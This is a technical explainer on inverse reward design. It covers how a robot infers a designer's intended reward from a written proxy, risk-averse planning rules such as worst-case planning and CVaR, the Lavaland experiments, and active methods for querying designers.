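The first of the two approximations in the 2017 paper replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The robot plans once for each sampled proxy and stores the feature counts φ₁, φ₂ and so on. In the corrected form that Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives, the estimate for a candidate w is

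Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

The extra term at the front uses φ_w, the feature counts that the robot would collect if it planned with the candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found by experiment that including this term helped. The dissertation suggests that this is because the largest term in a sum of exponentials often makes up most of the total, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the one that is optimal for w.

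In the lava example, suppose the sample is a single proxy that leads to the dirt path. Without the extra term, Ẑ is e⁻⁴ for all three rewards, so every likelihood is 1 and the robot learns nothing. With the extra term, the estimate for R3 includes the grass path, which is optimal for R3, and R3's likelihood falls to 0.119. For R1 and R2, the extra term duplicates the dirt path, so their likelihoods are 0.5 instead of the exact 0.881. The posterior for R3 is then about 11%, which is much closer to the exact 6% than the one third it would be without the extra term.

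Each new candidate requires solving one planning problem to find φ_w. Ratner and colleagues use a similar estimate, with proxies drawn from weights between 0 and 1. They then explore the candidates with the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk of the same family as Ramachandran and Amir's. The method is feasible in environments small enough for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but planning remains the bottleneck in larger ones.

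### Pretending to have seen demonstrations

The second approximation does away with the list of proxies. It borrows the constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which adds up the exponentials for all possible paths:

Z(w) = (Σ over paths ξ of exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

With this constant, the likelihood is

exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w) = (exp(w·φ̃) / Σ over paths ξ of exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

The bracketed expression on the right is the maximum-entropy probability of one demonstration with feature counts φ̃, so raising it to the power β gives the probability of β such demonstrations. The robot therefore plans with the proxy in the training environment, records the average feature counts, and runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen the designer produce those counts β times. It uses a larger β, and so more imaginary demonstrations, when it assumes the designer is better at designing rewards.

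This explains why the written reward at β = 1 gives R1, R2 and R3 the same probabilities as one real trip over the dirt squares did (47%, 47% and 6%). In this example, the approximation gives exactly the same posterior as the full method at every β, because the example is symmetrical, with one proxy for each path and a two-point gap between the paths under every reward.

The full method and the approximation give different answers if Alice could also have written a third proxy, with −4 for grass, that leads to the dirt path too. A designer with R1 or R2 would be equally likely to write either of the two proxies that lead there, so the chance of writing Alice's proxy falls to 47%. A designer with R3 would still mostly write the grass proxy, so the chance of writing Alice's proxy only falls from 12% to 11%. The full method therefore raises the probability of R3 from 6% to about 10%, while the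 approximation keeps it at 6% because it counts paths instead of proxies.

Neither answer is obviously right. Nobody knows exactly which rewards Alice considered, and it is odd that a redundant option should make the robot less sure that she dislikes grass. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that when the robot has to guess which options a person was choosing from, a wrong guess can lead it to a worse reward. The demonstration shortcut avoids guessing which proxies were available, but it treats Alice as if she had chosen between paths, when she actually chose between rewards.

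### Why shifting the features changes nothing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that both the full posterior and the approximation stay the same if every path's feature counts shift by the same amount. Suppose a faulty counter adds one dirt square to every trip. Under R1 the two paths now score −5 and −7 instead of −4 and −6. The robot still prefers the dirt path, so each proxy leads to the same behaviour as before. In the formula, the numerator and every term of the constant shrink by the same factor, e⁻¹, which cancels:

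e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) = e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.881

The same proof works for any shift φ₀, with the factor exp(β w·φ₀) in place of e⁻¹. This property is sensible because the zero point of a measurement is usually arbitrary. A reward also does not become more probable by scoring every path highly, since only differences between paths matter.

A feature's weight can therefore be undetermined even when the feature appears in the training environment. If every route through Alice's garden crossed exactly one lava square, the lava weight would again cancel, and the posterior for R1 and R2 would be the same as in a garden with no lava. To learn anything about lava, the robot needs a training environment where some proxies lead it across more lava than others.

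The invariance also means that the sampled rewards have no common zero, so a total of −5 under one and −7 under another may differ only because their zeros differ. Hadfield-Menell told the AXRP podcast that this made his first attempt at cautious planning fail completely.

### Reading a reward in context

The comparison with everyday speech extends to models of pragmatic language, which describe how listeners use context to work out what a speaker means. These models have two levels of listener. A literal listener takes words at their dictionary meaning, and a speaker chooses words that will give this listener the right idea. A more sophisticated listener then works backwards from the words to what such a speaker probably meant.

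In IRD, the literal listener is a robot that optimizes the proxy, and the speaker is the designer, who picks a proxy that will make that robot behave well. The IRD robot works backwards from the designer's choice to infer the intended reward. Jeon and colleagues treat verbal instructions the same way, and show that their version is equivalent to a standard model of pragmatic reasoning. For example, a robot that never moves obeys the order "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The robot can work that out only if it considers what else the person might have said.

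In the interview, Hadfield-Menell drew the general lesson that anyone following an instruction should consider the situations in which the person who gave it expected it to apply. An employee told to "keep costs down" before a routine week would be wrong to apply that instruction to an emergency.

A pragmatic robot is harder to predict than a literal one. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, compared Emacs, a text editor that does exactly what its user types, with Google, which guesses what the user meant. He finds Emacs much easier to reason about, and argued that predictability is very desirable in powerful AI systems. Hadfield-Menell replied that with complex AI systems, predictable often means "predictably bad". His point holds for the literal robot, which predictably drives into the lava, but the designer of a pragmatic robot still has to predict behaviour that depends on a prior and a value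 of β as well as on the reward.

The model also stops after one round of this reasoning. Alice writes as if the robot will take her literally, and the robot interprets her on that assumption. If she knew that it would interpret her words, she might write something else, and the robot would have to allow for that. Hadfield-Menell defended the simplification by saying that the method is meant for designers who haven't thought everything through.

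One limitation of IRD is that it treats the training environment as given, even though people choose their test cases, often to show what they consider important. If Alice went out of her way to include a flower bed in the training garden, that suggests she cares about flowers, but IRD doesn't use this information.

### How a written reward differs from a demonstration

Jeon and colleagues describe both demonstrations and designed rewards as choices. A person giving a demonstration chooses among all the paths they could have taken, and the robot can score the chosen path directly. A designer chooses among rewards, and the robot can score a reward only after working out what behaviour it leads to in the training environment. To do this, the robot needs a model of that environment and of how the robot Alice had in mind would plan in it.

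In exchange, writing a reward requires less of the person than giving demonstrations. Alice doesn't have to steer the robot or know how to steer it well, because the robot finds the route itself. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation presents this as a way to reduce the burden of giving demonstrations. This helps most with tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but can't produce it, such as controlling a robot arm with many joints.

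Demonstrations also provide stronger evidence as they accumulate, which is how five trips almost ruled out R3. A written reward is a single piece of evidence, and simulating more trips with it teaches the robot nothing more about Alice. To reach the same confidence from the written reward, the robot would need β = 5, and somebody has to supply that value as an assumption about her skill.

Both kinds of evidence show which behaviour is best in the training environment, but they reveal little about how the person would rank the others. In the flight example, the finished reward is good evidence that Alice wanted the $7 nonstop flight, but it doesn't show whether she would prefer a cheap overnight flight or a more expensive daytime one. Mindermann and colleagues remark that a human assistant who knew only that Alice dislikes layovers would struggle with that question too.

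## How should an agent act when several rewards remain possible?

After reading Alice's reward in context, the robot gives R1 and R2 a probability of 47% each and R3 the remaining 6%. To choose between the lava path and the detour, it also needs a decision rule, which turns the spread of scores for each plan into a choice. Two robots with the same posterior can take different paths if their rules differ.

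### Planning with the average reward

The standard rule is to maximize expected reward. Under this rule, the robot crosses the lava, as it did after one demonstration, because the lava path's expected score is 0.532 × (−1) + 0.468 × (−11) = −5.68, which is higher than the detour's score of −6.

This rule ignores how far apart the possible scores are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in the appendix to their paper that it amounts to planning with the average reward. For a linear reward the reason is one line of algebra:

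E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

The left side is the average of the path's scores under every reward, and the right side is the path's score under the average weights. In the example, the average weights are −1 for dirt, −2.87 for grass and −4.68 for lava, and the lava path again scores −5.68. A robot given only these average weights as its reward would make the same choice as one that considered R1, R2 and R3, here and in any other environment. Ramachandran and Amir's proof for demonstrations uses the same step, because a fixed policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards of the individual states.

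The average planner can still be more cautious than a robot that takes Alice's written reward literally. Her reward gives lava a weight of zero, so the literal robot would cross the lava to avoid a detour of two dirt squares, while the average planner would accept a detour of up to five. It does so only because R1, R2 and R3 all make lava either harmless or bad. If the prior on the lava weight is a bell curve centred on zero, the good and bad possibilities cancel out, and the average planner treats lava just as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that, in practice, maximizing the expectation wouldn't differ much from optimizing the proxy.

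On the podcast, Filan asked why an agent should do anything other than maximize expected utility, the textbook account of rational choice. Hadfield-Menell answered that caution makes up for a prior, such as a bell curve, that doesn't represent catastrophic or irreversible failures. The lava example supports this by showing that an average planner's caution depends on its prior. If R2 gave lava −11 instead of −10, the lava path's expected score would be −6.15 and the average planner would take the detour. If R2 gave lava −1,000, the same planner would accept a detour of more than 400 squares.

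Filan added that making extreme values more likely in both directions would not be enough, because the good and bad extremes would still cancel out. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the extra probability would have to go only to the bad extremes. He thought it might be easier to change the planning rule than to adjust the prior until the robot behaved well. That is a reasonable engineering argument, though it implies that a good enough prior would make the special rule unnecessary.

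The equivalence with the average reward also assumes that the robot has nothing more to learn before it acts. Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023), wrote that uncertainty about the reward matters only while there is still information to gain about it. A robot that could find out whether lava is harmful would have a reason to keep R1 and R2 separate instead of averaging them.

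### Planning for the worst case

For a robot that has to act on what it knows, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose a form of risk-averse planning. The robot draws a set of sample weights from the posterior, and looks for the path whose lowest score across the samples is as high as possible:

maximize over paths ξ: min over samples w of w·φ(ξ)

If the samples include R1, R2 and R3, the lava path's worst score is −11 and the detour's is −6, so the robot takes the detour. This calculation doesn't use the probabilities, so the robot would do the same whether R2's probability was 90% or 1%, as long as R2 was among the samples.

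This version picks a single worst reward for the whole path. In the other version that they tried, the robot picks a worst reward separately for every step:

maximize over paths ξ: Σ over steps t of (min over samples w of w·φ(sₜ))

where φ(sₜ) holds the features of the square that the robot occupies at step t. The two versions agree in the lava example, because R2 is at least as harsh as the other rewards on every terrain. They can disagree when there are two unfamiliar terrains. Suppose one sample gives lava −10 and ice 0, and the other gives lava 0 and ice −10. A path over one square of each scores −10 under both samples, so its worst case as a path is −10. Step by step, the robot counts −10 for the lava from one sample and −10 for the ice from the other, which makes −20. Offered a detour worth −15, a robot that plans per path crosses the lava and ice, and one that plans per step takes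 the detour. The extra caution is a mistake here, since neither sample makes the crossing cost more than 10 points.

Planning per step has a practical advantage because it gives each square one fixed value, so the robot can use any ordinary planning method. The worst case for a whole path can't be divided among its squares, so finding the best path takes a different technique. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite an approach that uses linear programming.

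Planning per step also needs fewer samples. Suppose a robot draws 20 samples to judge three unfamiliar terrains, each with an independent 20% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one sample makes all three terrains harmful at once is about 15%. Without such a sample, the robot underestimates how bad a path across all three could be. If it plans per step, it only needs each terrain to be harmful in at least one sample, not necessarily the same one, and the chance of that is about 97%.

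### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Worst-case planning compares scores from different rewards, which have no common zero. Inverse reward design can't distinguish R1 from a version of R1 that takes 20 points off every path. Replacing R1 with that version doesn't affect a planner that maximizes the average score across rewards, since every plan's average falls by the same amount.

Lowering R1 by a constant can reverse a worst-case planner's decision, even though the constant carries no information about what anyone wants. With the lowered version of R1 among the samples, the lava path scores −21 under R1 and −11 under R2, while the detour scores −26 under R1 and −6 under R2. Both paths now score worst under R1, where the lava path scores higher, so the robot crosses the lava.

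The remedy is to pick a reference point and, under each reward, subtract its score from the score of each path, which removes any constant. But the choice of reference then influences the decision, as the table shows for the two paths in the test environment.

| Scores relative to | Worst case of lava path | Worst case of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (R1 lowered by 20) | −21 | −26 | Lava path |
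| The detour | −5 | 0 | Detour |
| The lava path | 0 | −5 | Lava path |
| The training route (4 dirt squares) | −7 | −2 | Detour |
| All available paths, as log Z(w) | −5.01 | −5.01 | Tie |

When the reference is one of the options, it always scores zero, and the robot chooses another path only if that path is better under every sample. The robot therefore falls back on the reference when its samples disagree. Hadfield-Menell concluded on the podcast that the designer has to supply this behaviour. A robot that doesn't know what to do can't work out from its own uncertainty what to do instead.

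Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. One was the starting state, whose features they set to zero. A robot with this reference tries to stay where it is when the possible rewards rate every other option very differently. Staying still is a sensible default for a robot in a garden, but a poor one for a car on a motorway.

Another was the average feature counts the robot would collect in the training environment by following the proxy. In the example, these are the four dirt squares, worth −4 under all three rewards. With this choice, the robot falls back on what it did in training, as closely as the new environment allows. Hadfield-Menell described the effect on the AXRP podcast as a check on whether the trade-offs in the new environment resemble those in the old one.

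The remaining reference was log Z(w), the logarithm of the constant from the maximum-entropy formula, which roughly measures how much reward is available in the environment. Subtracting it turns a path's score into the logarithm of the probability that someone with weights w would take it. The robot then looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every reward. In the lava example the paths tie, because each falls 5 points short of the best path under one of the rewards.

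### Between the average and the worst case

Another weakness of using the worst case over a set of samples is that the result depends on how many samples the robot draws. If R2 had a probability of 1%, ten samples would include it about 10% of the time and a hundred samples about 63% of the time. The number of samples, which the programmer probably chose to save computing time, would therefore determine how cautious the robot is.

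Investors have long faced a similar trade-off between return and risk, and measures from finance avoid this problem because they use the probabilities. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) applies two of them to uncertain rewards. The value at risk at level α is the highest score that a plan reaches or beats with probability α. At α = 0.95, the plan does at least this well except in the worst 5% of cases. A path that scores −1 with probability 96% and −1,000 with probability 4% therefore has a value at risk of −1, the same as that of a path that always scores −1. Value at risk limits how often failures happen but does not measure how severe they are, as *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out.

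Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst cases. For the path just described, the worst 5% consists of four parts at −1,000 and one part at −1, so the average is about −800. When there is a list of separate rewards, the edge of the worst 5% can fall in the middle of one of them, and Brown and colleagues use a definition that handles this:

CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)]

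Here X is the plan's score under a reward drawn from the posterior, and σ is a trial value for the edge of the tail. CVaR equals the ordinary average at α = 0, where the tail is the whole distribution, and approaches the worst case as α approaches 1.

At α = 0.5, for instance, the robot averages the lava path's score over the worst half of the probability. The path scores −11 under R2, which accounts for 46.8 of those 50 percentage points, and −1 over the other 3.2, so CVaR is −10.37. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes CVaR as the lowest expected score that someone could produce by changing the probabilities within a limit. At α = 0.5, no probability may more than double. Doubling R2's share to 93.7% and leaving 6.3% for the other rewards gives −10.37 again. So a robot that maximizes CVaR behaves as if an opponent could change its posterior within that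 limit, while a worst-case planner behaves as if the opponent could choose the reward.

Brown and colleagues also combine the tail with the average. Their method, called BROIL, maximizes

λ × (expected score) + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. At λ = 1 this is average planning, and at λ = 0 only the tail counts. If α is 0.95, R2 fills the whole tail of the lava path, so its CVaR is −11. The lava path then beats the detour only if

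λ × (−5.68) + (1 − λ) × (−11) > −6

which requires λ to be above 0.94. The robot takes the detour unless the expectation gets more than about 94% of the weight. The two paths have almost the same expected score, so even a little concern for the tail decides the matter.

BROIL works with any posterior over rewards, whether it came from demonstrations or from a written reward. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, but BROIL's objective is a linear program solvable in polynomial time. BROIL still faces the reference-point problem, which one version addresses by measuring each policy against the demonstrator's performance under the same reward.

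No formula determines the right λ. Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The two are equally uncertain, but a mistake by the car could kill someone, so the car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum cleaner can probably carry on.

Subtracting a penalty for variance to make an agent careful can lead it to choose an option that is worse under every possible reward. Suppose a path is equally likely to score −5 or +95, while the detour scores −6 for certain. The path is better in both cases. Its average is 45 and its variance is 2,500, so with a penalty of one point per unit of variance it scores −2,455, and the robot takes the detour. The penalty counts unusually high scores against an option as well as unusually low ones. Worst-case planning and CVaR both choose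 the path.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design with worst-case planning in Lavaland, a grid where a robot moves north, south, east or west over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training environment was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test environments had 5% lava and kept the same ratio of dirt to grass, with 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. A program generated the maps at random, making neighbouring squares more likely to match.

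The experiment compared IRD robots with a literal robot that planned directly with the proxy, measuring the share of runs in which each robot entered at least one lava square. Two kinds of IRD robot approximated the computationally intensive constant Z̃(w) in different ways. One used a random sample of proxies, and the other used the maximum-entropy shortcut, which treats the proxy as a set of demonstrations.

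In two conditions the robot had ready-made features for the terrain, and the experimenters drew the proxy's weights at random. The side-effects condition was Alice's problem. A lava feature existed but was always zero in training, so the proxy's weight on it was meaningless. The reward-hacking condition gave the robot two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. Both sensors were always right in training, but in the test one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that took its proxy literally would head for the lava if the proxy relied on the second sensor. An IRD robot considers it equally likely that the designer meant to rely on the first sensor, and under that reward the lava square counts as grass. Because the robot plans for the worst case, it goes to a square that both sensors identify as the target.

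In the other two conditions, the robot could not observe the terrain type directly. It received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a bell-curve distribution that depended on the type of terrain, and none of the numbers stood for lava. The designer had forgotten that lava might exist, and wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observations condition, the proxy was a linear formula that predicted a square's value from its 50 numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, a program labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy then gave each label its value.

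A robot can avoid lava in this setting without having a concept of lava. Suppose one of the 50 numbers responds to heat and barely varies between dirt, grass and target. The reward weight on that number hardly affects behaviour in training, so the posterior includes both rewards that penalize heat and rewards that favour it. A lava square with a high heat reading gets very different scores under these rewards, so a worst-case planner avoids it.

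The IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot in both conditions with ready-made features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the avoidance there as reliable. Results were much the same with raw observations, but every method did considerably worse with classifier features. The classifier had no label for lava, so it gave each lava square one of its three other labels. If it chose among them at random, with equal probability, at least one of five lava squares would be labelled as a target 87% of the time, and one such square is enough to attract the literal robot. The IRD robots had a harder inference to make than when the proxy was already a linear formula on the raw numbers, which made a matching reward easy to find. Here the proxy behaviour came from planning over the labels, and the robots had to find a linear reward on the 50 raw numbers that reproduced it and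 also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

Before running these tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their planning methods on the side-effects and reward-hacking features. Taking the worst case per step rather than per path made the largest difference and was substantially more robust. They suspected that this was because a small sample rarely contains one reward that is bad for every terrain at once. Among the reference points, the training feature counts did best. They attributed this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a path much like one it might have taken in training, and they expected the best choice to vary from one situation to another. The planner in the main experiment had therefore already done well on two of the four conditions, but this comparison does not establish whether it would do as well in surroundings less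 like its training.

The measure also favours caution. A robot that never left its starting square would never enter lava, so the share of runs that enter lava doesn't measure how many useful paths the IRD robots gave up. The experiment also compared them only with a literal robot, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the posterior from the benefit of the planner. Testing a robot that used the same posterior but planned for the average reward would have helped to separate the two.

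NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2017, published it with peer reviews that raised other concerns about the submitted draft. One reviewer recommended acceptance and considered the "simple toy MDPs" suitable as a proof of concept, but wanted to see a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a human. No person wrote a reward for Lavaland, so the results can't show whether designers make the kind of mistakes the method assumes. Another reviewer asked what to do about the prior, which the draft did not discuss. The prior matters especially for a worst-case planner, because it alone determines how bad an unfamiliar square could be. The third reviewer thought the approach worked in the problems tested, but asked what the error bars meant and where the literal robot appeared in the chart of results.

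### Avoiding good surprises

The robot avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, and it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. This has become the main objection to planning of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised it themselves, although none of the reviewers did.

Suppose the unfamiliar square is worth either +100 or −10, with equal odds. A path over one dirt square and this square scores +99 or −11, which is 44 on average, while the detour scores −6. The worst-case planner compares −11 with −6 and takes the detour. It would do so even if the prize were a million points, because it ignores the best possible outcome. With the tail again at −11, the mixed rule crosses the square once the expectation gets more than about 9% of the weight, compared with 94% for the lava. A λ of 0.5 would therefore keep the robot off the lava and still let it collect the gold. The rule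 can make this distinction only if the prior includes a large prize, so it doesn't help a robot whose prior treats everything unfamiliar the same way.

Brown and colleagues cite the lava robot as an example of treating the world as completely adversarial, which can make an agent too cautious. A robot that avoids every new patch of red flooring in case it is lava will leave those patches uncleaned. They also note that too much caution can be a problem even when the stakes are high, as with a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

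*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a small single-author study, compared planners on 12-by-12 grids while the robot was still learning the reward from a simulated person's answers. One planner used the average reward. The others used either the worst case at each step, over 10 or 100 samples, or the average minus a variance penalty with a coefficient of 1 or 100. These cautious planners chose paths with more predictable rewards but earned much less true reward while the robot was uncertain, and in the plotted examples they kept it close to its starting square. The smaller variance penalty did best among them. The loss disappeared abruptly once the robot was almost sure of the reward, which was also when the average planner's behaviour became optimal. Liampas calls the tendency to pass up safe, well-rewarded paths "blindness to success", and warns that a large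 enough variance penalty could make a robot prefer a harmful action with a certain reward to an intended action with an uncertain one.

The average planner's higher reward is partly expected, because by definition no other rule gets more reward on average if the posterior is accurate. A cautious planner is useful when the posterior understates the chance of disaster, or when people care more about the worst outcomes than the reward function reflects. Liampas's test averages true reward over randomly generated grids and isn't designed to detect either case.

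Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answered the objection by proposing that the robot ask the designer follow-up questions, which they expected to be the key to dealing with mistaken objectives. In the lava example, a reliable answer would let the robot cross in the 53% of cases where lava is harmless and take the detour in the others, for an expected score of −3.34. That is 2.34 points better than the average planner does without asking, so even a robot with no aversion to risk should ask if asking lowers its score by less than that.

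Asking requires someone who can answer well and in time. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that a self-driving car may do better not to wait for its passenger to decide, because a person who has to refocus on the road and work out what is going on would probably make a worse choice than the car's own best guess.

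## Can designers give better evidence than one reward function?

A designer usually has time to answer a robot's questions, at least before the robot goes into use, while a passenger in a moving car may not. Alice could write several rewards instead of one, choose between rewards that the robot shows her, or try out a new garden that it suggests. These methods all keep the observation model of inverse reward design, in which people tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are looking at.

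### One reward for each environment

Designers normally tune a single reward until it works in every training environment. This is frustrating because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. In independent reward design, which Ratner and colleagues proposed, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and doesn't need to care whether it works anywhere else. If the designer writes w̃₁ for environment M₁, w̃₂ for M₂ and so on, the posterior is

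P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Each factor after the prior is the likelihood from inverse reward design for one environment.

Suppose Alice adds a second garden, where the robot can cross either 4 dirt squares or 1 lava square. She wants R2, so she writes −1 for dirt and −10 for lava, and leaves grass at 0 because this garden has none. Her only other option is a reward that sends the robot over the lava. At β = 1, she would choose the reward she wrote with probability 0.998 if R2 is true, but only 0.018 if R1 or R3 is true. After the first garden, R1 and R2 each had a probability of 47%, and R3 had 6%. Multiplying these by the new likelihoods and rescaling raises R2's probability to 98%.

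One of Alice's rewards wrongly gives lava no penalty, and the other wrongly gives grass no penalty. Averaging their weights would give −1 for dirt, −1.5 for grass and −5 for lava. The robot would then cross the grass in the first garden, because two grass squares would score −3 and four dirt squares −4. Multiplying the likelihoods avoids this mistake because it treats each reward as evidence only about the choices that reward affected.

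The formula assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent. Suppose Alice wants R3 but habitually overrates damage to grass, so she writes −3 for grass in five gardens like the first. Each reward multiplies the odds of R1 against R3 by about 7.4. The robot would treat the five rewards as independent evidence and multiply the odds by about 22,000, even though the same habit produced all five.

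Ratner and colleagues planned with the average reward of the posterior, so their robot was no more cautious when the rewards that were still plausible disagreed. They wanted to make rewards easier to write, and their results don't show whether cautious planning helps.

### Testing separate designs with people

In the first study, 30 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk used sliders to set the weights for different terrains in five grid worlds. No grid contained every terrain. Each person first wrote a separate reward for each grid and then one reward for all five, so they had more practice when they began the joint task. In the second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm in a home. The arm had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. The order of the separate and joint tasks varied in this study.

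Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it much easier. In the grid study, the average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

Some of this gain could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the jointly designed reward, as if the designer had chosen it separately in each environment. This reduced the regret of the joint designs in the grid study, but separate designs still had significantly lower regret in both studies. This is good evidence that dividing the work helps, though the comparison is a little unfair to joint design, because a joint reward is often a compromise and the model treats it as the designer's free choice for every environment.

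Three more grid studies, with 80 participants each, varied the conditions. The average gains were smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Separate design had the clearest advantage when each grid contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains per grid, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, participants had to think about every weight for every grid. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

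The studies also found that rewards that are easier to write tend to be less informative. A reward is quick to write when many different rewards would produce the desired path, but it then gives little evidence about which one is true. Participants took longer in environments where few rewards worked, but the results transferred better to new environments. In those harder environments, separate design no longer had a statistically significant advantage in regret.

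The largest difference between these studies and real reward design is that participants did not have to decide what they wanted the robot to do. The screen showed them the path that a hidden true reward would produce, and they adjusted the weights until the robot followed it. This let the researchers measure regret against that reward and kept disagreements about the task from affecting the results. The studies therefore show that people can translate a known path into weights more easily one environment at a time, but they did not test how well people judge which path is best.

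### Choosing between a few rewards

Additional rewards still reveal only the best behaviour in each environment. In the flight-booking example, Alice's finished reward shows that she wants the $7 nonstop flight but not how she feels about flying overnight. Mindermann and colleagues restrict her options to learn about such preferences. Their method, active inverse reward design, offers her a small set of rewards, called a query, and she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.

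In one query, Alice chooses between two rewards that ignore stops. The program would book a $6 overnight flight under one and an $8 daytime flight under the other. Alice wants neither flight, but she prefers the $8 one. If the flights have the same number of stops, her answer suggests that she would pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight. She could not have shown this by writing her best reward, because the program would have booked the $7 flight anyway.

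Comparisons between inferior options can provide a lot of information. If a perfectly reliable designer picks the best of five rewards, as in ordinary inverse reward design, there are five possible answers. If the program instead presents pairs of rewards until the designer's choices determine a complete ranking, there are 120 possible rankings.

To decide what to ask, the program estimates how much each query's answer would tell it about the true reward. This quantity is called the expected information gain:

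information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is entropy, measured here in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain on average given the true reward, because she sometimes answers inconsistently. Subtracting the second term stops the program from choosing questions just because their answers are unpredictable.

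Suppose the program assigns equal probability to two possibilities: Alice would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, or she would pay nothing. At β = 1, she picks the $8 flight over the $6 one with probability 73% in the first case and 12% in the second. Her answer has 0.98 bits of entropy, of which 0.68 come from noise in her choices, so the query gains 0.30 bits. If she were indifferent between the two flights in both cases, her answer would have one full bit of entropy, but the query would gain nothing.

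There are about 75 million ways to choose a query of five rewards from a pool of 100, too many to check them all. Mindermann and colleagues instead build each query one reward at a time, adding whichever reward raises the information gain most, which takes about 500 checks. In their tests, this method did as well as searching through 10,000 random queries.

The rewards in a list can be hard to compare if they differ in many weights at once. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also designed feature queries, in which Alice sets only a few weights, for example with sliders, and the program fixes the rest. The program chooses which weights she sets and the values of the others to gain as much information as possible. Fixing the other weights lets her judge each setting by the behaviour it produces. One feature query can cover many rewards without showing her a long list.

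They tested both kinds of query on simulated flight choices, with 20 features per flight, and on a 10-by-10 grid where a robot should approach some objects and avoid others. After as few as five queries, even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret in new environments than repeated inverse reward design with the full set of proxies. Larger sets did better on the first query because they quickly revealed the best behaviour. Choosing small queries by information gain improved the results substantially.

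The method could also recover true rewards in which features interact, even though Alice's options were all weighted sums. It can do this because it learns from the behaviour that each option produces. But when the program wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident in a wrong reward, and regret stayed high.

A program, rather than a person, answered all of these queries, using the same formula and the same β of 0.5 as the inference. The results therefore measure how fast the method learns when its model of people is exactly right. Mindermann and colleagues expected real designers to choose more accurately from a few options than from many, but left testing this to future user studies.

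A small experiment suggests that the form of feedback affects how well designers set rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Participants watched 15 pairs of clips labelled with an expert's preferences, and each time they changed the weights, they saw the new total reward for each clip. One group also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert's preferences. Agents trained on that group's rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the other group. The groups had only six and five members, so both averages are very uncertain.

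Even with the score, participants changed the weights an average of 44 times. They could not watch an agent trained on their own reward, so the experiment doesn't test the assumption that trial and error leads to good behaviour in training. It suggests that β depends on the designer's tools as well as their skill, which makes it risky to reuse a value of β from one design process in another.

### Choosing the next environment

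Queries about a single training environment can't resolve the uncertainty about lava, because R1 and R2 give the same score to every path in the first garden. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and proposed choosing environments as well as questions.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a way for designers to give better evidence than one reward function. Usually, an engineer writes a reward, eventually comes across a situation where it fails, and revises it. With this method, the robot speeds up the cycle by proposing the next environment to design for. The designer then supplies a reward for that environment alone, or one that works in all the environments so far. The robot updates its posterior and proposes another environment.

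The robot picks the environment where the designer's next reward should reduce its uncertainty the most. In the lava example, asking Alice to write a reward for another garden like the first would gain about 0.12 bits, almost all about R3. Asking her about the garden with 4 dirt squares or 1 lava square would gain about 0.92 bits, because the best path there differs between R1 and R2. Computing the gain exactly would mean considering every reward the designer might write, so He and Dragan simplify by assuming that the designer writes the true reward. The robot also looks only one proposal ahead.

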